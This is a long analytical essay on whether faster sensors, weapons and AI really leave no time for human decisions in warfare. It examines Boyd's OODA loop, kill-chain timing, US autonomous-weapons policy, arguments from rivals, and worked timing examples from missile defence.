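# Is decision-cycle compression in warfare real or overstated?

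## The claim and the parts of a decision cycle

A decision cycle is the sequence in which an armed force notices something, works out what it is, chooses a response, acts, and checks the result. Decision-cycle compression is the shortening of the time this takes. The idea usually comes with a prediction that sensors, missiles, drones and artificial intelligence are shortening the cycle so much that a person will soon be too slow to take part in it. This prediction appears in debates about air defence, drone warfare, targeting software and nuclear warning, and it is one of the main arguments for letting machines choose targets and fire without human approval.

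Lieutenant General Michael Groen, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, made a version of this claim to a Washington audience in 2020. According to Breaking Defense's *JAIC Chief Asks*, he compared a force using traditional planning against an opponent with AI to the lancers who charged machine guns in 1914. The reasoning is that the side that finishes its cycle sooner changes the situation before the other side has acted. The slower side's decision is then out of date when it arrives, and the lag grows with each round.

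Arguments of this kind tend to bundle three claims:

- some engagements leave no time for a person;
- faster decisions usually win;
- therefore human judgment must leave war in general.

The conclusion needs much more than the two premises. We can't generalize from a missile that arrives within seconds to a bombing campaign that a staff plans four days ahead. Even if the faster side usually wins, removing the person helps only if the person caused much of the delay and the choices stay about as good. Groen stopped short of the conclusion. He complained about manual staff work, briefing slides that described the enemy as it was the day before, and units under fire waiting on the radio while a headquarters worked out how to support them. Software could fix all of these problems and still leave the decision to the commander.

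### Boyd's loop

Most writing on the subject goes back to John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who became a military theorist and died in 1997. His version of the decision cycle is the OODA loop: observe, orient, decide, act.

The idea began with air combat in the Korean War, where American F-86s fought Soviet-built MiG-15s. Boyd thought the outcome depended less on the raw performance of the aircraft than on how easily a pilot could see what was happening and adjust, which cockpit design could determine. *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), a posthumous edition of Boyd's briefings, presents the lesson as "fast transients": a fighter should gain and lose energy more quickly than its opponent while turning more tightly, so that its pilot can switch manoeuvres before the other pilot has adjusted to the last one. Boyd then generalised from dogfights to war, arguing that a force should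 work at a faster tempo than its adversary or, better, get inside the adversary's loop.

The tempo was meant to confuse the enemy. An opponent whose mental picture no longer matches events will overreact to some things and miss others. Boyd therefore wanted to lengthen the enemy's decision cycle as well as shorten his own, and deception can lengthen the enemy's without his own side moving faster.

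Boyd described orientation as the most important part of the loop because it shapes the other three. He meant the picture of the world that a person brings to a situation, built from inheritance, culture, past experience and what is happening now. A pilot who expects an attack from above looks up, and may take an ambiguous speck for an enemy aircraft. So orientation is hard to treat as a step that engineers can shorten from ten seconds to one, and if it is wrong, a faster loop leads to the wrong action sooner.

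The familiar picture of four steps in a ring hides this, and Boyd was partly to blame. *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, from the Boyd blog Slightly East of New, traces the phrase "OODA loop" to the mid-1970s at the latest. Boyd was still describing a straight sequence in 1989, and he sketched the fuller loop only in the 1990s.

Boyd's views on command fit poorly with how others now use his work. After failures such as the evacuation of Saigon and the aborted 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran (Desert One), the military responded with more sensors, more computers and bigger fusion centres. Boyd objected that this made hardware the solution. He expected speed to come from people who had trained together and trusted one another, and could therefore act without long explicit orders. He warned that speed without that harmony ends in chaos.

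Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* describes a case in which the side with the slower loop wins. One side prepares a long deception and watches how its opponent reads events. The opponent cycles faster, but each cycle takes it further in the wrong direction. On this reading of Boyd, the deceiver counts as having the quicker loop because it controls the pace and shape of the action. This keeps the theory consistent with the case, but if "quicker" can mean "better at controlling events", then "the quicker side wins" is close to true by definition and lends little support to buying faster machines.

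Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, reports related complaints from scholars that the loop is too simple, focuses too much on speed, is of little use beyond air combat and has too little empirical support. Defenders answer that Boyd meant the loop as an analogy for how commanders think and adapt, not a tested model. Both sides may be right, but an analogy cannot establish that faster decisions usually win. Johnson also argues that machines cannot supply orientation at all. This argument relies on the limits of machine learning in 2022, so it has aged less well than his reading of Boyd.

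### From sighting to impact

To find out where the time goes, it helps to take a single strike apart. Soldiers call the whole sequence a kill chain.

| Stage | What happens | What mostly sets its length |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A radar, camera or soldier picks something up | Range, coverage, how often the sensor looks |
| Transmission | The sighting reaches someone who can use it | Radio links, incompatible networks, queues |
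| Identification | People or software work out what it is and exactly where | Quality of the picture, need for a second look |
| Decision | Someone checks the rules, matches a weapon to the target and approves | Legal and civilian-harm checks, reaching the right officer |
| Weapon flight | The aircraft or launcher gets into position and the weapon travels | Distance and speed |
| Assessment | Sensors check the result | Smoke, weather, a free sensor |

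American airmen use a slightly different list: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, the "target" step can be the longest because staff must check restrictions, estimate harm to civilians, choose a weapon and obtain approval. If the sensors lose the target, the staff may have to return to the "fix" step, or even the "find" step.

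The same doctrine covers both planned targeting, which works 72 to 96 hours ahead, and targets that appear unexpectedly, for which the whole process may have to finish in minutes. The recommended ways to work that fast mostly keep people in the process: run steps in parallel, keep aircraft ready, and settle priorities and guidance before any target appears. An armed drone that finds its own target can merge the first two steps.

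Benitez (2017), in *It's About Time*, recounts that someone reported seeing Saddam Hussein in Baghdad at about 2 p.m. on April 7, 2003. Commanders re-routed a B-1 bomber at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. the strike had left a crater. Roughly four fifths of the hour passed before the bomber turned, but that time must also have included passing the report along, checking it and finding an aircraft, as well as human deliberation. Hussein survived. A faster process might have caught him before he left, or it might have hit the wrong building earlier, and it is impossible to tell which from the times alone.

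### Two tests

The claim that a person has no time is a claim about necessity, and simple subtraction can test it. Start with the time budget, which runs from the first possible detection to the last moment at which acting still helps. For an interceptor, that is the last moment at which hitting the incoming missile does any good. Take away the time the machines need and the time the weapon spends in flight. What remains is available to a person. In symbols, with budget *B*, machine time *m*, flight time *f* and the time a person needs *p*, there is no room for a human decision only if

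*B* − *m* − *f* < *p*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a ship detects a missile 60 seconds before impact. Its sensors and computers use 10 seconds and its interceptor flies for 20, which leaves 30 seconds for an operator who needs 15. If the missile flies lower and the radar detects it only 40 seconds before impact, 10 seconds remain and the operator no longer has enough time. A radar on a mast or an aircraft might detect the missile early enough to restore the lost seconds, so a lack of time for a human decision can result from the ship's equipment as much as from the limits of human speed.

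The term *p* is awkward because the time a person needs depends on the task. Pressing a button when a light comes on takes a fraction of a second. Noticing that a supposed missile is climbing like an airliner takes longer. Only the time needed for that kind of judgment is worth protecting, because a person who reacts without understanding the situation adds little.

Faster decisions can also be useful where they are not necessary, and that calls for a test of advantage. If a whole cycle takes time *T* and the human step within it takes *h*, then removing the human step speeds up the cycle by a factor of at most

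*T* / (*T* − *h*).

In another illustrative case, a 5-minute cycle includes a 30-second approval. Removing the approval shortens the cycle by 10 percent, from 300 seconds to 270, which makes it about 1.11 times as fast. If the same approval is part of a 40-second cycle, removing it makes the cycle four times as fast. Computer engineers know this arithmetic as Amdahl's law.

The formula gives an upper limit because steps overlap. An officer who approves a strike while the bomber is on its way may add no delay. Any software check that replaces the officer also takes some time.

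The same formula also supports a serious argument for compression. As machines shorten the other stages, *T* falls while *h* stays the same, so the person accounts for a larger share of the delay. If automating everything except the 30-second approval cuts the 5-minute cycle to one minute, removing the approval then doubles the speed. Each round of automation therefore strengthens the case for the next. The gains are limited by stages that software cannot shorten much, such as the flight of a shell or the drive to a firing position. Their value also depends on the target, since saving half a minute may decide whether a strike hits a moving launcher but makes no difference against a bridge.

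### Where the person stands

Removing a person from a cycle can mean several things. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement before it happens. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a supervisor stops it. Under pre-authorisation, a person decides in advance the conditions under which the machine may fire, for example by switching on a ship's defences and defining what counts as a threat.

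American policy uses different categories. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, while an operator-supervised one can select and engage targets by itself, but the operator can override it. A fire-and-forget missile counts as semi-autonomous, though operators may be unable to recall it after launch. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* complained in July 2026 that people routinely conflate such terms. The wording may change, since a presidential memorandum of June 2026, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*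 describes, ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that.

The necessity test applies to a veto as well as to an approval. If a machine fires ten seconds after it selects a target and the supervisor needs fifteen seconds to understand the situation, the supervisor can stop only the next shot. A supervisor "on the loop" has then, in effect, authorised the first shot in advance and can only watch it.

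Pre-authorisation avoids the time limit because the person decides in advance. An article in War on the Rocks argues that human judgment mostly belongs at this stage anyway, and that talk of loops falsely suggests continuous oversight, which even existing conventional weapons lack. That is a fair point about homing missiles, but a person who sets conditions in advance is judging a type of situation, and the one that arises hours later may be of a type nobody considered.

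*Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026), a proposal from the US National Defense University, would have machines sense, orient and execute within limits set by a human supervisor, who would take direct control at the moment of decision. The paper treats handing that moment to machines as an unacceptable trade-off. But the machines would still do much of the orienting, which on Boyd's account shapes the decision before the supervisor makes it.

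### Four reasons for removing a person

The reason discussed so far for taking a person out of a decision cycle is that there are only seconds to act. Militaries have at least three other reasons, and advocates of autonomy often cite evidence for one reason as if it supported another.

An operator may have too few seconds to respond, which is a problem of latency (the delay between an input and the response to it), or too many decisions to make, which is a problem of throughput (the number people can handle in a given period). The Department of Defense recognises both problems when it exempts some operator-supervised defences from senior review so that they can protect bases and crewed vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A single fast missile is a time-critical attack, while a hundred slow drones are a saturation attack, even though each drone might leave an operator plenty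 of time if it came alone.

Slow decisions and backlogs both cause delay, but they have different remedies. Suppose an officer takes 30 seconds to approve a target, or 120 an hour, while targeting software sends 600 an hour. After an hour, 480 targets are waiting, which is four hours' work. Targets now wait a long time for approval, even though the officer works as fast as before. Five officers could keep up, as could one officer if the software sent fewer and better candidates. Adding people helps less when the decisions depend on one another, such as when a ship must divide a few interceptors among many missiles arriving at once.

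Losing the communications link is a different problem from running out of time. When jamming or terrain cuts the radio, a drone pilot may have minutes to decide but no way to send the decision to the drone. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive, since replaced, had a separate rule for this, which barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform from choosing new targets when it lost contact. Much of the War on the Rocks article's case for autonomy is that forces in the Indo-Pacific may have to fight without reliable communications, which would be a good reason for autonomy even if every engagement lasted an hour.

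The last reason is a shortage of people. If each drone needs a trained pilot, an army with more drones than pilots will want one person to manage several. This overlaps with throughput, but the shortage lasts for months, while saturation may last for minutes. Speed hardly matters here, because software that flew drones somewhat more slowly than a pilot would still be worth having.

One way to distinguish the reasons for removing a person is to ask what might allow that person to return: earlier warning, more officers to share the approvals, a radio link that survives jamming, or a larger training school. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Stop Saying "AI"*, where they argue that a criticism of one kind of military AI often doesn't apply to another. The same is true of arguments in favour of military AI. For example, a jammed drone that finishes its attack alone is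 evidence of a problem with radio links rather than a shortage of time, because it would need the same software even if its pilot had ten minutes to decide.

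## The argument in military doctrine and its critics

The case for taking people out of the decision cycle usually runs through five steps, although few advocates set out all of them:

1. Weapons and sensors are getting faster.
2. The side that completes its decision cycle sooner tends to win.
3. Once machines handle the rest of the cycle, human approval is the slowest step.
4. Rivals will remove that step from their own forces.
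5. Therefore we must remove it from ours.

Measurement could in principle settle the claims about weapon speed, who wins and the slowest step. The claim about rivals is harder to check because it is a prediction about what other governments will choose to do. The conclusion also depends on an unlisted premise, that losing the human check would do less damage, through strikes on the wrong targets and friendly fire, than falling behind would.

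Even the claim about weapon speed is weaker than it sounds. Some missiles are much faster than their predecessors, but Bondar and Mande, of the Washington think tank CSIS, count about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and only 222 cruise and ballistic missiles in Russia's air campaign against Ukrainian cities in October 2025. These propeller-driven drones fly more slowly than an airliner and strain defences mainly through their numbers.

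Speed is also hard to isolate as a cause of victory. An army that decides quickly tends to have better radios and better-trained staff, and either could explain why it won.

Approval is the slowest step in only some kill chains, and much of the American military has not yet automated the other steps. Bondar and Mande describe each service building its own version of a network that was supposed to connect all of them. They also describe a hackathon the Army held in May 2026, where contractors worked on making their systems exchange data. Removing the officer who gives approval saves very little time if a sighting is stuck in an incompatible network.

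### Who makes the argument

John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, the head of an AI company, made one of the boldest versions of the argument in their 2017 essay *On Hyperwar*, published in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. They used "hyperwar" to mean a conflict in which people make almost none of the decisions inside the OODA loop, so responses become nearly instantaneous.

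Official strategies have been more careful, accepting that speed wins without proposing to remove the commander. In its 2022 strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a plan to link the sensors and weapons of all the services, the Pentagon proposed using automation and AI to help commanders understand situations and act sooner. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, quote Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, as promising in November 2023 that commanders would make faster and better decisions, while insisting that a human is always responsible for the use of force.

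The tone changed in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that he called for an "AI-first" force across the military. He also wanted AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, this demand implied that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints. It would let the government rather than the suppliers set the limits on use, but it does not specify how much decision-making to hand over to AI.

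Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review promised that by 2027 a "digital targeting web" would connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons. British policy since 2022 has nonetheless required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets.

The Chinese government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon. Chinese military writers usually call this "intelligentized" warfare, in which every military function uses AI. Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military, found in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that some of these writers expected combat eventually to move faster than humans can think. She also found that American programmes had influenced their early thinking, so Chinese and American statements do not independently confirm the same trend.

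Documents like these are good evidence of what governments believe and what they intend to buy. The Pentagon set up its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with $225 million, and CSIS puts the budget request for 2027 at roughly $54 billion, about 240 times as much. Spending on that scale gives officers and contractors a reason to describe war in ways that justify the budget. They may still be right, but a general's statement that war has become too fast for people is not evidence of how many seconds a particular operator had to decide.

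The newest American plans also depend less on decision speed than the rhetoric suggests. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a plan to put the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, which should begin operating by October 2027. The mission statement she quotes is about building affordable uncrewed systems quickly, adapting them and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than you do. These goals could be worth pursuing even if a person had to approve every strike.

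Hegseth named the project after Agincourt, where English longbowmen beat a larger French army in 1415, and compared the longbow with cheap drones that defeat expensive weapons. Vincent points out that France went on to win the war.

### The premise about rivals

The prediction about rivals makes the argument urgent. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the White House's June order on military AI, President Trump presented the prediction as fact, stating without an example that competitors were already using AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

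Bondar and Mande do offer one, Russia's V2U drone, but their account of it is inconsistent. They write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest. A few pages later, they write that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems" and use this claim to argue that indefinite caution is not a neutral choice. The difference matters because fielding a drone that can finish an attack without a radio link is a much smaller step than no longer asking people for approval.

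Suppose, though, that a rival really will remove human approval. Whether the other side should follow depends on the stakes, and a simple model helps to show how. Let *a* be what a side gains by being the only one to remove approval, *b* what it loses by being the only one to keep it, and *c* the cost of the extra mistakes that follow removal. If both remove it, neither gains an advantage and both pay for the mistakes. One side's results are then:

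| | Rival keeps approval | Rival removes approval |
|---|---|---|
| This side keeps approval | 0 | −*b* |
| This side removes approval | *a* − *c* | −*c* |

If the harm from mistakes (*c*) is greater than both the gain (*a*) and the loss (*b*), a side should keep approval whatever its rival does, so the argument "they will, so we must" is wrong. If the harm is smaller than both, each side does better by removing approval whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither side needs to predict the other's choice to make its own.

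The forecast matters when *b* is larger than *c* and *c* is larger than *a*. Suppose *a* = 2, *b* = 6 and *c* = 4. If its rival keeps human approval, a side loses 2 by removing its own. If the rival removes approval, the side loses 4 by doing the same and 6 by keeping it. Each side would prefer to keep approval if it trusted the other to do so, but an exaggerated report about the other could lead both to remove it.

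Rivals have difficulty trusting each other here because an approval step may be only a software setting, which outsiders cannot see and an army could change overnight. A government's doctrine is some evidence of its plans, but governments also have reasons to exaggerate or hide what they can do.

The sizes of *a* and *b* depend on how much time removing human approval saves, which has to be measured. If approval takes 5 percent of a kill chain, both are probably small, and an army can safely let its rival have the advantage. The model also leaves out other responses, such as decoys, which might work well against an opponent whose machines fire without human approval.

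### What the American rules require

The policy section of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve every shot. A defence official told NOTUS in June 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop", but its standard of "appropriate" human judgment allows a decision that someone made hours earlier. The directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon either, as Breaking Defense reported when the current version came out in January 2023.

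Most of the directive's demands apply long before a battle. Unless an autonomous weapon falls into an exempt category, the Department of Defense requires three senior officials to approve it before formal development and three to approve it again before fielding. Testers must try it against adversaries who adapt. If engineers later change the algorithms substantially, or commanders want to use the weapon against substantially different targets, it may need a new review. During an engagement, the weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator.

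The exemptions cover several of the cases where people have the least time. They include supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles, and deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. These defensive exemptions apply only to weapons that target objects, such as incoming missiles. The directive does not cover cyber operations, although attack and defence there can both run at computer speed.

An American commander who needs a weapon that fires without approval for each shot can have one if it passes the required reviews. Those reviews may delay the weapon's fielding, but they do not slow an engagement.

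Debate about the rules often mixes up these two kinds of speed. The White House was talking about procurement when it complained in June that earlier bureaucracy had slowed the adoption of AI. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, asked Hegseth in a letter how he would limit the risks if a revised directive sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. A revision could easily cut testing without changing the operator's role, or the other way round.

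The White House's deadline for revising the directive fell in early September 2026. No new text seems to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version is still the one to consult. In March, Human Rights Watch warned in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that Hegseth's January memorandum had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. That warning looks premature, since in June the Pentagon was still citing the directive as its policy and the White House had just ordered an update to it.

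People who know the policy well disagree about how much will change. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Breaking Defense that he did not see the June order as "a dramatic break". Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about a revision, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to write the human role into law.

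Software that recommends targets may be a bigger gap in the rules than weapons that fire by themselves. Bondar and Mande want the directive to treat any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention as a weapon, even if it only commands other weapons. The House Armed Services Committee went further in its 2027 defence bill, which would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". The Senate's version would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS points out that the senators did not specify what that judgment would involve.

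### Judgment and orientation

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, dispute the idea that the person in a decision cycle is just a slow component. They argue from economics that when something becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheaper printers raise the demand for paper. By this reasoning, machine learning makes good data and clear judgment more valuable, because it makes statistical prediction easier and prediction needs both to be useful.

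If software finds a thousand vehicles a day where analysts used to find fifty, someone still has to decide which are worth a missile and how much risk to civilians is acceptable. Each decision may now affect twenty times as many vehicles. Goldfarb and Lindsay add that good data and clear judgment may be scarce in war, so they expect AI to bring uncertainty and organisational friction, and to make people more important.

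An advocate of automation can accept nearly all of this and still propose pre-authorisation, in which people exercise their judgment beforehand by setting rules. The economic argument is about how much judgment is worth and doesn't settle when someone should exercise it. The argument is stronger where nobody can write adequate rules in advance, such as when a column of trucks might be carrying either soldiers or fleeing families.

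A second reply is that software may come to exercise judgment as well as make predictions. That would weaken the contrast Goldfarb and Lindsay rely on, but someone would still have to decide whether the software's judgment was good enough.

Johnson, who doubts that machines can supply orientation, also worries about what happens when many automated decisions depend on one another. He draws on Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents in complex organisations. Perrow called a system tightly coupled if its parts depend on one another so closely that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. A complex system needs people on the spot who can improvise, but a tightly coupled one needs a swift response from the centre, so a system that is both has no good way to organise its recovery. Johnson thinks AI makes these problems worse. He also thinks confining it to tactical decisions would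 do little to contain the consequences, because even a minor clash can matter strategically.

How far this applies depends on the weapon. A ship's gun that fires only at objects closing on the ship reacts very quickly, but its short range limits the damage from one mistake. The danger grows when software connects hundreds of sensors and weapons, each acting on what the others report. The Pentagon's command-and-control strategy aims to build roughly this kind of network. Johnson concedes that automation generally helps when the information is good and the judgment is precise and fairly predictable. Those conditions hold in some missile defence but not in most ground combat.

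### Human checks at machine speed

Hill and Gerras, who give their own views and not the War College's, also cite Perrow but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that even if people make better decisions than machines, people won't be able to make those decisions properly once the rest of the kill chain runs at machine speed, so a human check will fail even where the rules require one.

Hill and Gerras use an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy* as their model. In it, Lucy and her friend Ethel wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. As the belt speeds up, they hide the chocolates they cannot wrap in their mouths and clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and has the belt sped up again. Hill and Gerras expect officers who face an endless queue of machine recommendations to act in much the same way. Officers would approve recommendations in bundles, accept them without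 the required checks, or quietly change the software's settings so that fewer cases reach a person. Because the system is tightly coupled, these shortcuts would then cause trouble elsewhere. Hill and Gerras conclude that machines with the power to kill without human intervention are "probably inevitable".

Their direct evidence from war comes from remarks by Israeli officers about a targeting system in Gaza. One described giving each target about 20 seconds and adding nothing except a stamp of approval. That supports the prediction about officers who accept recommendations unchecked. The rest is a forecast about a kind of war that nobody has yet fought, and their claim that human-machine teams will "almost certainly" fail in it is too strong.

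The problem Hill and Gerras describe is mainly one of throughput, so it matters who sets the pace. An army whose own software produces too many targets can slow the software down or assign more officers. Hill and Gerras doubt that extra officers will be available, because everyone else will be overwhelmed too, but that partly depends on how many people the army trained and how many targets it decided to pursue. Their argument is much stronger for a ship facing a hundred incoming drones, because the enemy sets the pace.

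Some of the shortcuts would be ordinary on-the-loop supervision or pre-authorisation if commanders had agreed to them. They become deceptive when officers adopt them secretly while their superiors still believe that a person has examined each target.

Hill and Gerras also suggest that a machine built to take account of human risk might choose more compassionately than a person who relies on a machine. They cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others, who found that people judged job applicants to be less human, and less capable of complex thought, when told that an algorithm had selected them. If something similar happens with targets, having a person review the machine's choices may protect civilians less than one would hope. But hiring decisions are very different from air strikes, and the finding doesn't show that the machine would do better alone.

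If Hill and Gerras are right about overloaded officers, their argument also creates a problem for the White House, whose June memorandum requires military AI to be controllable. The memorandum defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. A kill chain that runs too fast for anyone to check its targets would have trouble meeting that requirement, even if an officer formally approved each strike.

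## How many seconds missile defence allows

Missile defence provides the best evidence that some engagements leave no time for a person to decide. The claim is unusually easy to check there because distances and speeds largely determine how much time is available.

### A ship and a sea-skimming missile

A missile that flies just above the waves stays behind the curve of the Earth until it is quite close. A ship's radar can first detect it at a distance of about

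*d* = 4.12(√*h*₁ + √*h*₂),

where *d* is in kilometres and *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. The factor of 4.12 allows for the atmosphere, which bends radar waves slightly downwards and so carries them a little past the visible horizon. For a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, *d* = 4.12(4.47 + 2.24), or about 27.6 km.

Suppose the ship wants to destroy the missile 5 km away, using an interceptor that averages 900 metres per second. The time left depends mostly on whether the missile flies below the speed of sound or well above it:

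| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From the horizon to the ship | 92 s | 33 s |
| From the horizon to 5 km away | 75.5 s | 26.6 s |
| Interceptor's flight to 5 km | 5.6 s | 5.6 s |
| Left for everything else | about 70 s | about 21 s |

"Everything else" includes the machines' work as well as the crew's. If the radar and computers need 10 seconds, the crew has a minute to judge the slower missile and 11 seconds to judge the faster one. Both times are best cases, because reflections from the waves can hide a small missile well after it crosses the horizon.

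*Using Kill-Chain Analysis to Develop Surface Ship CONOPs* (Smith, 2010), a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, compared 18 anti-ship missiles against a ship armed like an American destroyer and concluded that missiles should fly lower and faster to get through. Speed appears to matter more under the formula. Flying at 2 metres instead of 5 would cut the time the ship has to defend itself from 21 seconds to about 17, while increasing speed from 300 to 850 metres per second cuts it from 70 seconds to 21.

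A delay in firing can remove the chance of a second shot, even when there is still time for the first. If the ship fires at the faster missile as soon as it appears, the interceptor meets it about 14 km away. If that shot misses, the crew has about 5 seconds to notice and fire again for an intercept at 5 km. If the crew spends 10 seconds on the first decision, the first intercept happens about 10 km away, and there is no time for another attempt. The crew could instead fire two interceptors at once, so the delay may mean using an extra interceptor rather than losing the ship.

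### How long people take

Pressing a button when a light appears is one of the quickest responses a person can make. In the nineteenth century, Francis Galton measured reaction times below 190 milliseconds in young people, according to *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015). Recent studies have found longer times, partly because the test computers add delays.

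Recognising something familiar takes little longer. Experimenters have flashed photographs for a fiftieth of a second and asked people to press a button if they saw, say, an animal or a vehicle. Correct answers began to outnumber mistakes after about 260 milliseconds, including the time taken to move the finger, according to *Opinion on the event-related potential signature of automatic detection of violated regularity*. But a missile operator usually sees a symbol on a screen, and recognising it that quickly doesn't establish whether the computer has labelled the object correctly.

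Working out a situation takes seconds. A fairly close civilian comparison is a driver who has to take over from an automated car. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.1 seconds to respond and another 3.9 to regain control. The times varied widely, and in one case regaining control took more than 21 seconds. A missile operator may be better prepared than these drivers but has to answer a harder question, whether the object is hostile.

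Ten seconds therefore looks like a reasonable minimum for a prepared crew to make an informed decision. It roughly fits the experience of the destroyer USS Carney, whose captain told Nieberg (2024, *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*) that an engagement took nine to 20 seconds from start to finish. Several missile-defence studies allow a more comfortable 30 seconds. By either standard, a crew has time to judge the slower sea-skimming missile and, if everything goes well, just enough time for the faster one.

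### Defences faster than a reflex

A rocket-propelled grenade that averages 250 metres per second covers 100 metres in 0.4 seconds. Active protection systems defend tanks against such weapons by detecting the warhead with radar and firing at it. These systems must react within milliseconds, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army relies on radar, counter-fire, and signal processing for active protection*. Breaking Defense described one system, Iron Curtain, as cutting warheads apart milliseconds before they would have hit the vehicle.

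An anti-tank missile fired from 2 km away might take eight seconds to arrive. An alert crew could notice it in that time but couldn't operate the defence by hand, because the interception happens so close to the tank that the timing must be almost exact. Automated systems that are fast enough can still miss. In tests in the 2022 fiscal year, the Trophy system stopped most of the threats fired at an Abrams tank, while the rival Iron Fist system still had shortcomings, according to *Active Protection System (APS) for Abrams and Bradley*, from the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E.

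The last-ditch equivalent on ships is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun with a range of about 1.5 km, according to Smith's thesis. A missile crosses that distance in 5 seconds at 300 metres per second, and in 1.8 seconds at 850. The crew may have been watching the missile for much longer, so they can decide beforehand to let the gun fire, but they can't wait until the missile is in range to decide.

Electronic countermeasures work on a much shorter timescale. A jammer can protect a ship by copying the pulses from a missile's radar and sending them back with a growing delay, so that the missile follows a false echo away from the ship. EMSOPEDIA, an online reference on electronic warfare, lists this among the ways to deceive a radar's tracking of distance, speed and direction. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so a delay of one microsecond makes the ship appear 150 metres farther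 away. An operator can decide when to switch on the jammer but could not time delays this short.

The defence of computer networks has the same structure. A link that carries 10 gigabits a second can deliver about 800,000 full-sized packets in that time, which leaves a filter little more than a microsecond for each. People write the rules that the filter applies. Wrongly blocking a packet is usually easy to correct. Hacking back at a suspected attacker is much more serious, and it rarely has to happen within the hour. So the speed of packet filtering is a poor argument for automating retaliation.

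### Shells, ballistic missiles and gliders

For anything that coasts most of the way to its target, range largely determines the flight time. A projectile that leaves the ground at 45 degrees, on a flat Earth without air, stays up for

*T* = √(2*R*/*g*),

where *R* is the range in metres and *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. A mortar shell that lands 4 km away is in the air for about 29 seconds, and a rocket with a range of 10 km for about 45. Mortar crews often fire more steeply, which lengthens the flight. A ballistic missile with a range of 150 km needs about three minutes, and one with a range of 1,500 km needs nine or ten once the powered part of the flight is included.

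A US Army briefing slide from the 2003 Iraq war gives similar estimates of three to four minutes from launch to impact for Iraq's Al Samoud and Ababil-100 missiles, and six to seven for the longer-range Al Hussein. Postol's *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* reproduces the slide.

The slide also breaks down how the Army spent that time when it warned its troops of one of the shorter-range missiles. The missile took about 40 seconds to clear the horizon and appear on the network, and the radars needed another 20 to get a good track. Staff then took 40 seconds to assess the threat and announce it, and the pager alert took 30 more. More than half of those 130 seconds were therefore spent handling the warning after the radars had a good track. Troops got only 30 to 45 seconds of actual warning. The Army found that it could save time by announcing that all of Kuwait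 was at risk, without waiting for an estimate of where the missile would land. Soldiers trying to reach a shelter depended on the pagers, while missile batteries had their own radars.

Hypersonic gliders are no faster than long-range ballistic missiles, but they give defenders less warning. A glider detaches from its rocket and flies much lower than a ballistic warhead, so a radar on the ground detects it later. By the horizon formula, a radar at a height of 20 metres could first detect a glider at an altitude of 40 km when it was about 840 km away. The glider would arrive seven minutes later at 2 km per second, or in under three minutes at 5 km per second. It can also turn, so the defenders may not know its target until late in that period. Three minutes is still enough for a person to make a decision, provided the interceptor doesn't need most of that time.

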